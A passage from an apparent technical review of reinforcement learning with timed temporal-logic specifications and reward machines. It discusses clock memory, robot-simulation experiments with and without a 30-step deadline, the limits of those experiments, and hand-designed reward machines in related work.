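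The main limitation the paper stresses is memory, because every reading that sets a deadline can add an entry to the list, which may grow without end. The experiments cap the list at 50 entries and discard new ones once it is full. Brihaye and colleagues show that an automaton for an MITL formula can group its clock values into a limited number of intervals, and that the limit depends only on the formula. For example, it can replace clocks at 0.42, 1.2 and 5.7 with the interval from 0.42 to 5.7. Bozkurt and colleagues suggest storing intervals as future work. That would also require a rule for combining the weights, which the 2014 automata don't have.

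Some rules need far less memory. Suppose the robot must return to the centre within 30 steps of every visit to a target. One return satisfies the rule for every visit since the previous return, so the robot only needs to store the time since the earliest of those visits.

### With and without a 30-step limit

That 30-step rule is part of the paper's main experiment, which uses five simulated systems: a cart with a pole, three robot arms and a robot hand. In each, the formula concerns one horizontal position x, rescaled so that it starts near 0. The partial task has only unbounded operators:

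F (x ≥ 3 ∧ F (x ≤ −3)) ∧ G (−6 < x < 6)

The agent must visit the right-hand target, then the left-hand one, and never leave the safe range. The full task adds a rule with a time limit:

G ((x ≥ 3 ∨ x ≤ −3) → F[0,30] (−2 < x < 2))

Episodes last up to 500 steps. The comparison agents train on the formula's robustness, which they receive at every step. Three of them observe the last 5, 50 and 500 values of x, respectively, and a fourth has a recurrent network that can learn what to remember. Each method trains for 400,000 steps with five random seeds.

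On the partial task, the reward machines soon reached a satisfaction rate of 1. They did better than the comparison agents on every system except one of the arms, Fetch, where the others were competitive. On the full task, the comparison agents' results fell sharply, while the reward machines stayed at or near the best possible rate and improved on Fetch. Leaving out the simulated noise made little difference to the satisfaction rate but usually lowered robustness.

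The drop fits what the formulas require an agent to remember. The partial task requires it to know only its stage in the sequence, while the full task also requires it to know how many of the 30 steps remain after it visits a target. But missing information can't be the whole explanation, because the agent with 500 past values could see the entire episode. The reward machines change both the memory and the reward, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

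The experiment also does not isolate the effect of the time limit, because the full task adds a requirement to return to the centre, and the limit is only one part of that requirement. A cleaner test would compare F[0,30] with an unbounded F in the same rule. A robot that returns to the centre after its last visit would satisfy the unbounded version, however long the return took.

Other details also call for caution. The theory uses different discount factors for accepting and other modes, but the experiments set both to 0.99. The clock automaton handles only the 30-step rule, and ordinary automata handle the rest of the formula. The published learning curves plot the highest of several neighbouring results, which hides temporary drops for all the methods.

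Neither task tests endless repetition. An agent can visit both targets, return to the centre and stay there forever. The satisfaction rates come from episodes of at most 500 steps, so they can't show whether a policy would leave the safe range at step 600. The experiment is evidence that the method can remember deadlines, but not yet that it can learn tasks like the baby patrol.

### Reward machines written by hand

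In an April 2026 proposal by Gómez Ruiz and colleagues, the designer draws the reward machine and uses short STL formulas to trigger its transitions. The diagram is easy to read, but no theorem connects its rewards to satisfying a longer formula.

One test of the reward machine used a grid where an agent has to pick up a key and open a door. On the largest grid, 12 by 12, agents with the reward machine averaged 0.98 out of 1, compared with 0.20 for agents with the environment's own reward. Results for agents with the environment's own reward were erratic, at 0.18 on a 6-by-6 grid but 0.97 on a 7-by-7 one, and there were only five training runs for each size. In a second test, on simulated highway driving, the designer still has to balance the penalty for staying out of the right-hand lane against the rewards for speed and safety. Changing that penalty changes how often the car keeps right.

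In *About Time* (Roy, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025), the designer also writes the machine, but the clocks are inside it. In the paper's example, a taxi has to pick up a passenger before a clock passes 14, and it earns extra reward for driving slowly. The agent can choose how long to wait before each action. The paper considers only runs of limited length, so its method doesn't cover endless tasks either.

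In their third test, Gómez Ruiz and colleagues use a time bound to help training without making it part of the task. A cart with a pole has to visit area A on the left, then move to area B on the right and stay there. It earns 1 point per step at first, 2 after reaching A, and 10 while it is in B. Some agents learned to stay on the left and collect 2 points per step. The designers therefore ended the episode whenever this formula became true:

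F[100,200] G[0,300] (x < 0)

The rule detects a cart that stays left of centre for 300 steps, starting between steps 100 and 200. With this rule, all ten training runs reached about 3,000 points, while some of the runs without it stayed near 800. An unbounded formula such as "the cart never reaches B" couldn't have detected the stuck cart, because a cart that is still on the left at step 400 might reach B later.
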